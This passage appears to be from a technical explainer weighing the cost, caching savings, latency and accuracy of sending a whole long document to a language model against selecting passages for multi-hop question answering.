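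Input tokens account for most of the cost of a question about a long document. A 256,000-token document costs $2.05 per question, while 64 chunks of it cost $0.26. OpenAI doubles the input rate for the whole request once a GPT-6 Astra prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, so a 300,000-token prompt costs $6 instead of $3. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* describes a single per-token rate across the full window.

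Caching can make sending the whole document cheaper than sending chunks. When successive prompts begin with the same text, Fable 5.2 reads that text from a cache for $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. The whole 256,000-token document then costs about $0.05 per question, a fifth of the price of 64 fresh chunks, which can't be reused in the same way because they differ from question to question. The first request costs more because the developer also pays to store the text. If storage costs 1.25 times the input price, as it does for Fable 5.1, sending the whole document becomes cheaper in total from the twelfth question on, provided the questions arrive before the cache expires.

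#### Delay

Anthropic states that the delay depends on the lengths of the prompt and output and on the amount of reasoning. For a 2,500-token evidence set, reasoning probably takes most of the time, and cutting the prompt to 800 tokens would save little time. Prompt length matters more for larger evidence sets. In the best case, Corallo and Papotti removed almost all of a 25-second wait by processing the passages in advance.

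Selection also takes time. A single pass with a small ranker is quick, but a search agent waits for the model in every round, so it can easily be slower than one long prompt.

#### The case for each

The main reason to send the reader every passage is that selectors tend to miss the second hop, and losing it hurts accuracy far more than keeping a few distractors. A strong reader loses little accuracy by searching through 20 passages, and ranking them recovers part of that loss. Caching also makes repeated questions cheap. For collections the size of HotpotQA's or MuSiQue's evidence sets, sending everything looks better than selecting passages, unless the developer has a ranker trained on similar questions.

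The case for selecting passages is stronger when the text is longer and the reader is weaker. MuSiQue readers gained 0.166 when only the supporting passages remained, and GPT-4.1 gained 22 points on the finance questions when it got only the needed values. Both gains assume perfect selection, and practical selectors have achieved only part of them. Still, with hundreds of thousands of tokens per question, reading everything takes so much compute that a generous selection can be reasonable even if it loses a little accuracy. In He and colleagues' tests, a generous selection meant at least 64 chunks, about 33,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of a complete MuSiQue evidence set.
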